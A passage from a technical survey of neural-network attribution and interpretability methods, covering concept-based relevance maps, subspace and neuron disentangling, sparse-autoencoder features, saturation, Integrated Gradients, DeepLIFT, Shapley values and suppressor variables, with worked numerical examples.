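CRP depends on each channel having one meaning. In a late layer of VGG-16, channel 361 responded to the thin white lettering of watermarks, which are common in training pictures of safes, whistles and can openers, but it also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. A map for this channel shows where it responded, but the user has to work out from the picture what it responded to.

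The opposite problem is a concept that occupies several channels. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that responded to buttons and had similar activations. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little or no relevance for either class. Merging the channels because of their similar activations would have hidden how the network distinguishes the two objects.

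*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from named concepts such as "yellow beak", which avoids having to choose channels. It computes a concept vector from segmented examples and averages it to one weight per channel. The concept's map is the product of two maps, one showing where the concept is present and the other showing the LRP relevance of the channels with positive weights.

Weighting each channel's relevance by a concept's direction lets the concept occupy several channels, but it can count a shared channel more than once. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, concept A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0.6, 0.8). When both are present, the neurons' relevances are 1.6 and −0.6. The weighted sums are 1.6 for A and 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for B, even though B has no effect on the output.

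### Directions with the most relevance

Chormai and colleagues learn new axes for a layer instead of using its channels. For each class, they collect 10,000 pairs of vectors from 500 training images. Each pair consists of the activation vector a at one position in the image and the response vector c, which contains the ratio of relevance to activation for each neuron.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the d directions, the columns of a matrix U, that have the highest average relevance:

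maximise E[(Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)], subject to UᵀU = I.

The solution is the d eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues, which a standard routine can compute. A backward pass through these directions alone then produces a heat map. Replacing c with a would give ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) without centring, which finds the directions with the largest average squared activation, whether or not the output depends on them.

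High relevance does not guarantee that a direction represents one concept. Suppose A is in every picture given to the two-neuron network and B is in half of them. The mean activation is (1.3, 0.4), and the response is always (1, −0.75). Because the response is constant, the single direction with the highest average relevance bisects the angle between the mean activation and the response, and is about (0.99, −0.17). Its relevance is 1.10 with A alone and 1.60 with both concepts, so B changes it almost as much as it changes the relevance of neuron 1. The direction (0.8, −0.6) ignores B and always has a relevance of 1, but PRCA does not select it because its average relevance is lower. The selected direction scores higher because most of the cancelling signal is in the perpendicular direction, whose relevance is −0.10 with A alone and −0.60 with both.

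Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) is the version intended to separate concepts. It divides the activation space into K orthogonal subspaces and computes the positive part of each subspace's relevance for every example. It then combines these values into an objective using two generalised means of the form (mean of tᵖ)^(1/p). The mean over examples uses p = 2, which favours subspaces that are highly relevant in a few cases. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. The mean over subspaces uses p = 0.5, which favours an even division, since 1 and 1 give 1, while 2 and 0 give 0.5. The method starts from random axes and alternates between increasing the objective and making the axes orthogonal again. It can stop at a solution that is not the best.

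For a basketball picture, four DRSA subspaces produced separate maps for the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

To evaluate the maps, Chormai and colleagues removed image patches in order of relevance, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels and measured how quickly the logit fell. For DRSA, they removed patches according to all four maps in parallel. The table gives the scores with LRP (lower is better). The largest standard errors for the three networks were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.42.

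| Method | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Four subspaces, DRSA with a in place of c | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| Four subspaces, DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

PRCA clearly found a better single direction than PCA in the first two networks, while the difference in ResNet18 was well within the error. Much of DRSA's gain in VGG16 came from following four maps at once, since random subspaces already achieved 60% of the improvement over the ordinary map. Maps also score higher on this test when they highlight different places, so it wouldn't show whether a method can separate the colour of a bird's eye from its shape, which was the original reason for wanting more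 than one map.

The second-last row shows the effect of leaving out the response. Using activations alone made the result somewhat worse in VGG16 but made no difference in NFNet-F0, and the difference in ResNet18 was within the error.

DRSA can also help find unwanted shortcuts. VGG16 partly recognised cartons by a watermark of Chinese characters, and the relevance of one subspace identified watermarked pictures with an AUROC of 0.909. Chormai and colleagues then added watermarks to a quarter of the test pictures that didn't show cartons, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's above-average relevance from the carton logit recovered 3.6 percentage points. They subtracted only this excess because the separation was incomplete and the subspace also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark.

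The user has to choose the number of subspaces in advance, and the subspaces must be orthogonal. As with orthogonalised concept vectors, orthogonality is the wrong constraint when the network encodes two concepts along overlapping directions.

### Splitting one neuron by its inputs

A neuron with two meanings usually receives its activation from different lower-layer units in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to separate the meanings. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, they calculate how much each unit i in the layer below contributed to it:

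Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where Aₖ is the neuron's activation and Aᵢ that of the lower unit. This is gradient times activation. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 100 vectors of contributions into groups, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the group whose centre is closest to its own vector.

Suppose a neuron adds up the activations of four lower units for "red", "shiny", "bristly" and "dark". A lipstick gives them activations of (2, 2, 0, 0), and a boar gives (0, 0, 2, 2). The neuron's activation is 4 and its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1) in both cases, so only the lower units' activations separate the two meanings. In ResNet-50, PURE found a neuron that responds to both lipsticks and boars, another that responds to dogs and mazes, and another that responds to printed letters and orcas.

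Dreyer and colleagues compared this with clustering the images by all the activations in the neuron's own layer. They cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and measured how similar the crops looked to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Compared with activation clustering, PURE produced groups whose crops were more similar within a group and less similar between groups. This held for three ResNets and for two to five groups. Clustering by contributions probably did better because the contributions exclude whatever else is in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the activations also varied with whether boats and aeroplanes were present.

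PURE splits a neuron into as many groups as the user requests, even if the neuron has only one meaning. With two groups, it failed to separate neurons that seemed to have three meanings. When many of the 100 images showed the same kind of insect, it sometimes put those images in a separate group even though the neuron responded to the same thing in the others.

The CLIP test also has a weakness, because a method can score well by producing groups that CLIP distinguishes but the model under study does not. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, although the network apparently used the same feature for both.

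Unlike PURE, which sorts images without changing the network, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* replaces a channel with new ones. If a channel is substantially relevant to two classes, the method computes the average lower-layer contributions for each class, using gradient times activation as described earlier. It treats the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5.

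It then sorts the channel's incoming weights into those that matter mainly for the first class, those that matter mainly for the second, and the rest. The first new channel gets the first and third groups, the second gets the second and third, and a residual channel gets only the third. Adding the first two channels counts the third group twice, and subtracting the residual channel removes one copy. This recovers the original channel, so the network's output stays the same.

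One channel in ResNet-50 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. After the split, each new channel responded mainly to one of the two. Across all the channels that the method split, the matching new channel averaged 114% of the original activation for the first class and 125% for the second. The other new channel averaged −9% and −21%, and the residual channel was close to zero.

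The method works only for pairs of concepts that belong to different classes, so it can't separate two concepts that both occur in pictures of cauliflowers. Its thresholds were also chosen by hand.

After the split, the original channel equals the sum of the first two channels minus the residual one, so the logit has the same derivative with respect to the clock channel as with respect to the cauliflower channel in every picture. A plain gradient at this layer therefore doesn't show which of the two concepts was present, but gradient times activation does, because the activations differ.

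### Sparse features

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier write a layer's activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its learned direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the autoencoder misses. Training typically minimises the squared length of ε plus a penalty on the total activation. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

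The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is vᵢ · g, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to x. Gradient times activation therefore gives feature i a score of aᵢ(vᵢ · g). With perfect features for A and B, the scores in the two-neuron network are 1 for A and 0 for B when both are present, so the shared neuron no longer disturbs them. Unlike DRSA, the autoencoder doesn't require orthogonal directions.

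The feature scores sum to (x − b − ε) · g, so they leave out any effect of the reconstruction error ε on the output. Training reduces only the length of the error vector, so even a short one can still matter if it points along the gradient. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) describes a GPT-4 experiment in which replacing activations with their reconstructions reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computation.

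A perfect reconstruction does not guarantee the right features either. If A usually accompanies B in the training data, the autoencoder might learn the tilted vector (1.1, 0.8) from the previous section for B. It can exactly reconstruct a picture that contains both concepts by setting this feature to 1 and the feature for A to 0.5. Both features score 0.5, so half the credit goes to a feature that a user would label "B".

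An autoencoder can also split one concept among several features. If two features share the direction of A and each has an activation of 0.5, each scores 0.5. Both may then rank below the single feature for a less important concept. This matters in practice because recovering a concept well took about ten features in the language-model experiments described earlier.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied the method to CLIP. They trained an autoencoder with 30,000 features on the image representation from the last transformer block, allowing at most 64 features to be active for an image. The output they explained was the cosine similarity between the image and a text such as a class name.

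They compared gradient times activation with the logit lens, a popular alternative that measures how well a feature's direction matches the text without accounting for the rest of the image. As an example that leaves out some details of normalisation, suppose the image vector is (3, 4), the text vector is (1, 0) and each coordinate is one feature. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6. The logit lens gives the second feature a score of 0 because its direction is perpendicular to the text vector. But removing that feature would raise the similarity to 1, since the image vector would then point in the same direction as the text vector.

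Gradient times activation gives 0.384 and −0.384, as in the earlier normalisation-layer example. The true effects of removing the features are 0.6 and −0.4, so the scores have the right signs but are only estimates. Because the scores add up to zero, a user can't read them as shares of the similarity.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores on 5,000 ImageNet pictures by setting features to zero in order of importance. Ranking features by gradient times activation reduced the similarity fastest, ahead of the logit lens, the logit lens times activation, Integrated Gradients and a measure based on activation alone. It also did best when they started with all features at zero and restored them in order. The test suits this score, which is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting a feature to zero, but the comparison is still useful because many users want to know that effect.

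Most of the features were hard to interpret because their most activating images had little in common. Those with higher activations were usually clearer (a correlation of 0.75), so a ranking that includes the activation also tends to favour features that people can name.

In a classifier for skin lesions, two of the most important autoencoder features responded to a red or pink background. Adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. This confirmed that the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. Because the test changed the pictures directly, its result doesn't depend on the autoencoder being right.

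Šula uses sparse features to improve the heat maps from TransMM, a method for vision transformers that combines attention weights with their gradients. For each image patch, Šula multiplies every feature's activation by its gradient, combines the products into one number and uses it to strengthen or weaken the patch's attention. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, this improved one measure of faithfulness by 10.5–34.8%, another by 9.7–43.0% and a patch-removal score by 1.8–10.8%. It still produces only one map per prediction, so the user can't see which concept made a patch matter.

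### What separation leaves of the difference

With correct features for A and B in the two-neuron network, B disturbs neither the gradient nor gradient times activation. So the argument that gradients are less affected by shared neurons doesn't apply at this layer.

The gradient still scores absent concepts, as explained earlier. This matters more with sparse features than with neurons, because almost all sparse features are inactive. In the CLIP autoencoder, at least 29,936 of the 30,000 features are zero for any given image, yet the gradient generally assigns a nonzero score to each of those zero features.

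In Šula's experiments, the improvement required multiplying the feature activations by their gradients; neither was enough alone. This is evidence for using both factors, but not for preferring a relevance rule such as gamma or z-plus, since the product is itself a gradient method.

Those rules can still give different results, because separating one layer doesn't change how they treat negative contributions in the layers above it. One concept can also change the gradient for another through nonlinear steps above the separated layer. None of these experiments compares plain gradients with those rules on the same separated features.

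Errors in the features affect both kinds of score, because multiplying by the activation doesn't correct a feature that includes part of another concept.

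## When either of two features would be enough

Even correctly separated concepts can get misleading scores when the input contains more evidence than the network needs. For example, a classifier can recognise a fire engine by either its ladder or its colour alone.

### Two inputs that both score zero

A network can compute the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the first section with a single ReLU:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

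*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this network to illustrate saturation. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off and both derivatives are 0. Removing one input raises the sum only to 0, so the output stays at 1.

Gradient times input and the basic relevance rule therefore both give each input a score of 0. The output is the bias of 1 plus nothing from the ReLU unit, so the relevances still add up to 1, but the bias gets all of it. Leaving the bias out of the denominator doesn't help, because the remaining total is zero and the shares become 0/0. The inputs matter because they switch off a unit that would otherwise cancel the bias, but a rule that divides the output among active units can't assign them relevance for that.

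Increasing both inputs can even lower their scores. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.45, the output is 0.9 and gradient times input gives each input a score of 0.45. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.55, the output is 1 and both scores are 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a jump in the opposite direction in a single ReLU with a bias of −10. The input's score is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, where the bias scores −10 and the output is only slightly above 0.

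A function can saturate without becoming completely flat. Sarpong and Commey use f = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 the output is 0.993, but the derivative is only 0.034. Gradient times input is also 0.034, about 3% of the output.

### Scores relative to a baseline

Integrated Gradients avoids this by measuring the slope along the way to the input as well as at the input itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

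IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average derivative along the straight line between them. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the two inputs add up to 1, and 0 after that. Each averages 0.5 along the line, so each input scores 0.5. In the smooth example, Integrated Gradients gives x the full 0.993.

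DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, gets there in a single backward pass. It runs the network once on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and once on the actual input, and records the change Δ in every unit. For a nonlinear function with one input z and output y, it replaces the derivative with the multiplier

m = Δy / Δz.

Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as derivatives, and an input's score is its multiplier times its change from the reference. (This is the Rescale rule, the simpler of two versions.)

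In the example network, the ReLU's total falls from 1 at the reference to −1, while its activation falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1 / −2 = 0.5, even though the derivative is 0. The weights from each input to the ReLU and from the ReLU to the output are all −1, so each input again scores (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

### When one input is slightly larger

A network that takes the larger of two pieces of evidence also needs only one of them. Let f = max(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. The gradient is (1, 0). Along the straight line from a zero baseline to this input, x₁ is larger than x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. If x₂ rose to 1.1, it would receive the entire attribution instead.

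Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, give a less extreme answer. They start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders. For d features, this is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

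where S runs over the sets of features without i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values.

If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it contributes 0.9 and x₁ adds the last 0.1. The averages are (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for x₁ and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for x₂.

| Measure | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9) |
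|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Drop when the input is removed | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Output with that input alone | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change, and the second row shows the effect of losing one input. Integrated Gradients measures which input drives the output upwards as both grow together. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the second and third rows, so x₂ gets credit for being able to replace x₁. The 0 from Integrated Gradients would mislead a user who wants to know whether the network responds to x₂ at all, and the Shapley value of 0.45 would mislead one who wants to know what to change.

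Researchers disagree about which answer is better. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where both inputs are needed. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues object that giving all the credit to the smaller input can hide that both are relevant. Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative parts of a unit's total and averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which they can be added. If a ReLU network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), this rule gives 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values.

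### What one score per input leaves out

A score of 0.5 for each input might suggest that each does half the work. But three quite different functions produce it at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, under both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values:

| Function | Score of each input | Derivative | Drop without one input | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
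| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either input is enough in the first function, each contributes independently in the second, and both are necessary in the third. The repaired scores show that both inputs matter, which the gradient does not show for the first function, but they don't show that the evidence is redundant.

Ancona and colleagues describe this limit with a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when all of them are removed. For the first function, both scores must be 0 when n = 1 but must add up to 1 when n = 2, so no pair of scores meets both requirements. They prove that the methods they compare, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

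Experiments by Ancona and colleagues suggest that this matters in trained networks. For a picture of a handwritten zero, they ranked the pixels by the effect of removing each one alone and by Integrated Gradients, then deleted them in order. Deleting by the first ranking changed the output faster at the beginning, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients did better. They suggest that many pixels in the centre mattered little individually but a lot together. In all their tests, scores from single removals predicted the effect of removing a random set of pixels less well as the set grew.

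One can measure the redundancy directly by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

This is −1 for the first function, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, one of the methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey, averages such differences over sets of the other features. It gives a score to each pair of features as well as each single feature, so the computation grows quickly with the number of features. An image with 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million pairs.

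### The price of the repairs

The baseline has to lack the evidence. If the baseline for min(1, x₁ + x₂) is (0.5, 0.5), the output is already 1 there and stays at 1 all the way to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs 0 again. A blurred picture of a fire engine could also fail as a baseline, because it may still be red enough for the classifier to recognize it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero.

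Several baselines can pass that check and still give different scores. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compare the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the output is zero. Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5 with the first baseline, but gives x₂ the full score of 1 with the second, because only x₂ changes. They also report that Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found cases where zero and average baselines gave most features scores of opposite sign. Sarpong and Commey consider this a problem only if researchers don't report their baseline or present the result as the only correct one. That is fair, but it leaves the choice to the user, who may not know which input values represent absence for the network. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the average frequencies of the four letters as the reference, or averaging the scores from several shuffled versions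 of the sequence used as references.

The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Raising x₁ to 1 before x₂ gives x₁ all the credit for min(1, x₁ + x₂), while the reverse order gives it all to x₂. Every path between the same two points satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths can also do this, as Shapley values do with all the paths that change one feature at a time. Symmetry therefore doesn't settle the disagreement about the maximum.

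These paths also pass through inputs unlike any in the training data. Real pictures may never contain half-strength features, or a fire engine's colour without its shape. When two inputs that are each 0 or 1 always agree in the training data, a network can learn either f = x₁ or f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), as the first section explained. Integrated Gradients gives the inputs scores of 1 and 0 for the first function, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The scores are right for each function, but they differ only because the functions differ on inputs the network never trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which combine parts of the input with parts of the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight path from a zero baseline can also leave the range of real data.

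Computing the integral usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. In the smooth example, where the correct value is 0.993, taking the derivative at the end of each of 20 equal steps gives 0.874, and taking it in the middle of each step gives 0.991. Using the end of each step gives only 0.985 even with 300 steps. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the approximation is too coarse.

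Shapley values require far more computation. An exact calculation for 20 features takes over a million evaluations of the model, one for each possible set of features. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in even a single order takes 10,000 evaluations, so in practice one has to sample orders or group the pixels.

DeepLIFT is fast, but its scores depend on how a network computes its function. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal. At (3, 1), with a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because the derivatives it uses depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on implementation a fundamental weakness of both DeepLIFT and LRP.

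Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, but not in recurrent networks that multiply activations by gates, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer add up to the change in output. This may partly explain why the two methods agreed so poorly in the recurrent networks that Jukić and colleagues studied. Attention layers also multiply activations, so they need special rules in DeepLIFT, as they do in LRP.

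### What attributions can't guarantee

Users often infer from a feature's high positive attribution score that increasing the feature will raise the model's output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such inferences can be no better than random guessing. The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. It also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

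Let g₁ = x and g₂ = min(2x, 2 − x). Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a zero baseline every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, g₁ has a slope of 1 and g₂ has a slope of −1. Any rule that predicts the sign of the slope from the score alone must make the same prediction for both functions, so it will be wrong about one of them and do no better than a coin toss. The same problem arises with more inputs. If a model is a sum of functions with one input each, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values score each input by the change in its own term, so replacing any term like g₁ with one like g₂ would leave every score unchanged.

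*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* names Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, as examples of methods its theorem covers. The theorem also appears to cover DeepLIFT, which Sarpong and Commey list as both complete and linear. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient correctly distinguishes g₁ from g₂ at x = 1, but only for changes small enough to stay on the same linear piece. Although it fails on redundant evidence, the gradient is therefore the safer choice for judging whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

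The result applies to common uses of attributions, such as describing a model's behaviour near an example, detecting reliance on spurious features and telling a rejected loan applicant what to change. It concerns what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate it when they summarise it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem describes what can happen within a class of models and doesn't estimate how often it happens in trained networks. Training may favour functions for which the scores are a better guide than in the worst case, but someone would have to show this for the models and the question at hand.

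A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), makes a related claim about rankings of correlated features. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to all the models unless it leaves the two features tied. That problem arises from the choice between models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to interpreting a single model.

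Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. For two candidate features, such as the ladder and the colour, this takes four evaluations: with both, with each one alone and with neither. The results distinguish all three functions that gave scores of 0.5 and 0.5. The test requires a realistic way to remove a feature, and someone must already suspect the right pair.

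## Correlated inputs and features used only to cancel others

In the function min(1, a + b), redundancy flattens the output and sets both derivatives to zero. When the redundancy is instead in the training data, so that two inputs always agree, the data don't determine their individual derivatives.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example and the target is x₁. A linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1.

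| Weights, and therefore gradient | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | What the map suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | Both inputs matter equally |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Only x₁ matters |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 3 | x₂ is evidence against the output |

Each map correctly describes its own model. The models differ only on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Multiplying by the input doesn't help, because it leaves all three maps unchanged at (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores.

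### Why training tends to split the weight

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since the two inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount. If they start at zero, they stay equal and end at (0.5, 0.5). With k copies of an input, each copy ends with a weight of 1/k.

The result depends on the starting weights. Training that starts from (0.8, −0.4) ends at (1.1, −0.1), because the difference of 1.2 between the weights never changes. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, removes such differences because the even split has the smallest sum of squares (0.5, compared with 1 and 13 for the other two models in the table). *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) states the general rule that weight decay keeps a linear model's weights in the span of the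 training examples. Here every example is a multiple of (1, 1), so the weights must be equal. A penalty on the absolute values would be the same for (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), since both add up to 1.

Splitting weight evenly among redundant inputs makes the evidence they carry look weak, as happens when an autoencoder splits a concept among several features. If ten copies of a pixel evenly share a total weight of 1, each has a weight of 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated pixel with a weight of 0.2. Adding up the ten scores would correct this, but this requires knowing that the pixels are copies.

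If two input features are always equal, their weights into each first-layer hidden unit receive identical updates, so without weight decay the random initial differences between those weights would survive training. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* compared input gradients before and after training on four image datasets. After training, the gradients were at least ten times as large and uncorrelated with the initial ones, and the paper concludes that the random initialization has little effect on the trained gradients. The difference in size supports this conclusion. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because any remaining first-layer differences would reach the output through upper layers that training had changed.

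### An input that only removes noise

Correlated inputs can also get large gradients when one of them carries no evidence at all. Let z be the quantity to predict and d a disturbance that is independent of it, with

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d.

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), which has the same magnitude for both inputs even though x₂ alone is useless for predicting z. x₂ is a suppressor, like neuron 2 in the two-neuron network from the earlier sections.

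Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on a patient's blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. They suggest that in photographs, lighting, weather or an object in front of the one to be classified could play the same role as age.

The suppressor can have the larger gradient, so keeping only the highest-ranked inputs does not reliably exclude suppressors. If the disturbance enters x₁ twice as strongly, so that x₁ = z + 2d, the model needs the weights (1, −2) to recover z. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, conclude from a similar example that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

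Cancellation doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse two classes, z = 1 and z = −1, where x₁ is z plus noise and x₂ is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the best possible classifier has weights in the ratio

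1 : −c·s₁/s₂.

In one of the settings they illustrate, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 1 : −1.01. Using x₂ here lowers the error rate from about 13% to about 3%, so we should expect a well-trained classifier to use it.

### Weights and activation patterns

In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a way to interpret linear models of brain recordings that avoids this problem. They distinguished a model's weights, which describe how to extract z from the inputs, from its activation pattern, which describes how the inputs vary with z. To get the pattern a, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

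a = Σw.

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance of one input with the model's output. In the suppressor example, the output is z, which varies with x₁ but not with the suppressor x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0) if z has a variance of 1. For the duplicated inputs, all three sets of weights have the pattern (1, 1), so the pattern doesn't depend on how training divided the weight between the two inputs. Brain-imaging researchers still use this transformation. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers of brain connectivity because their weights have no direct physiological meaning.

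However, the pattern can be wrong in the opposite way, by giving a high score to an input that has no effect on the model. If a model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is a copy of x₁ in the data, the pattern still gives x₂ a full score of 1, because it describes the data that accompany an output.

Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to deep networks by treating every neuron as a small linear model with its own pattern, estimated from training images. A neuron with a ReLU has to cancel disturbances only when its total is positive, so they estimated separate patterns for positive and negative totals. PatternNet runs the same backward pass as the gradient but replaces each weight with the corresponding entry of the pattern. PatternAttribution uses the product of weight and pattern instead, and produces scores comparable to relevances.

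At z = 1 and d = 5, the inputs are (6, 5), and gradient times input gives (6, −5). This is the sum of (1, 0), which comes from z, and (5, −5), which comes from the disturbance. PatternAttribution gives only the part from z, (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues say that such disturbance terms make maps from the basic relevance rule look noisy. The terms cancel in the forward pass but not in the map, because the rule scores each input separately.

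To find out whether this matters in a trained network, they estimated the signal in the input of every neuron of VGG-16, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear model could predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. The weight direction captured some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. They had the advantage of being fitted to this criterion, although on different images.

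A second test replaced 9 × 9 pixel patches with their average colour, in order of their scores, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. PatternAttribution with separate patterns for positive and negative totals performed best by a large margin. But a simpler version, with one pattern per neuron, did slightly worse than gradient times input. Good performance on individual neurons evidently doesn't guarantee a good map for the whole network.

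### Is it wrong to mark a suppressor?

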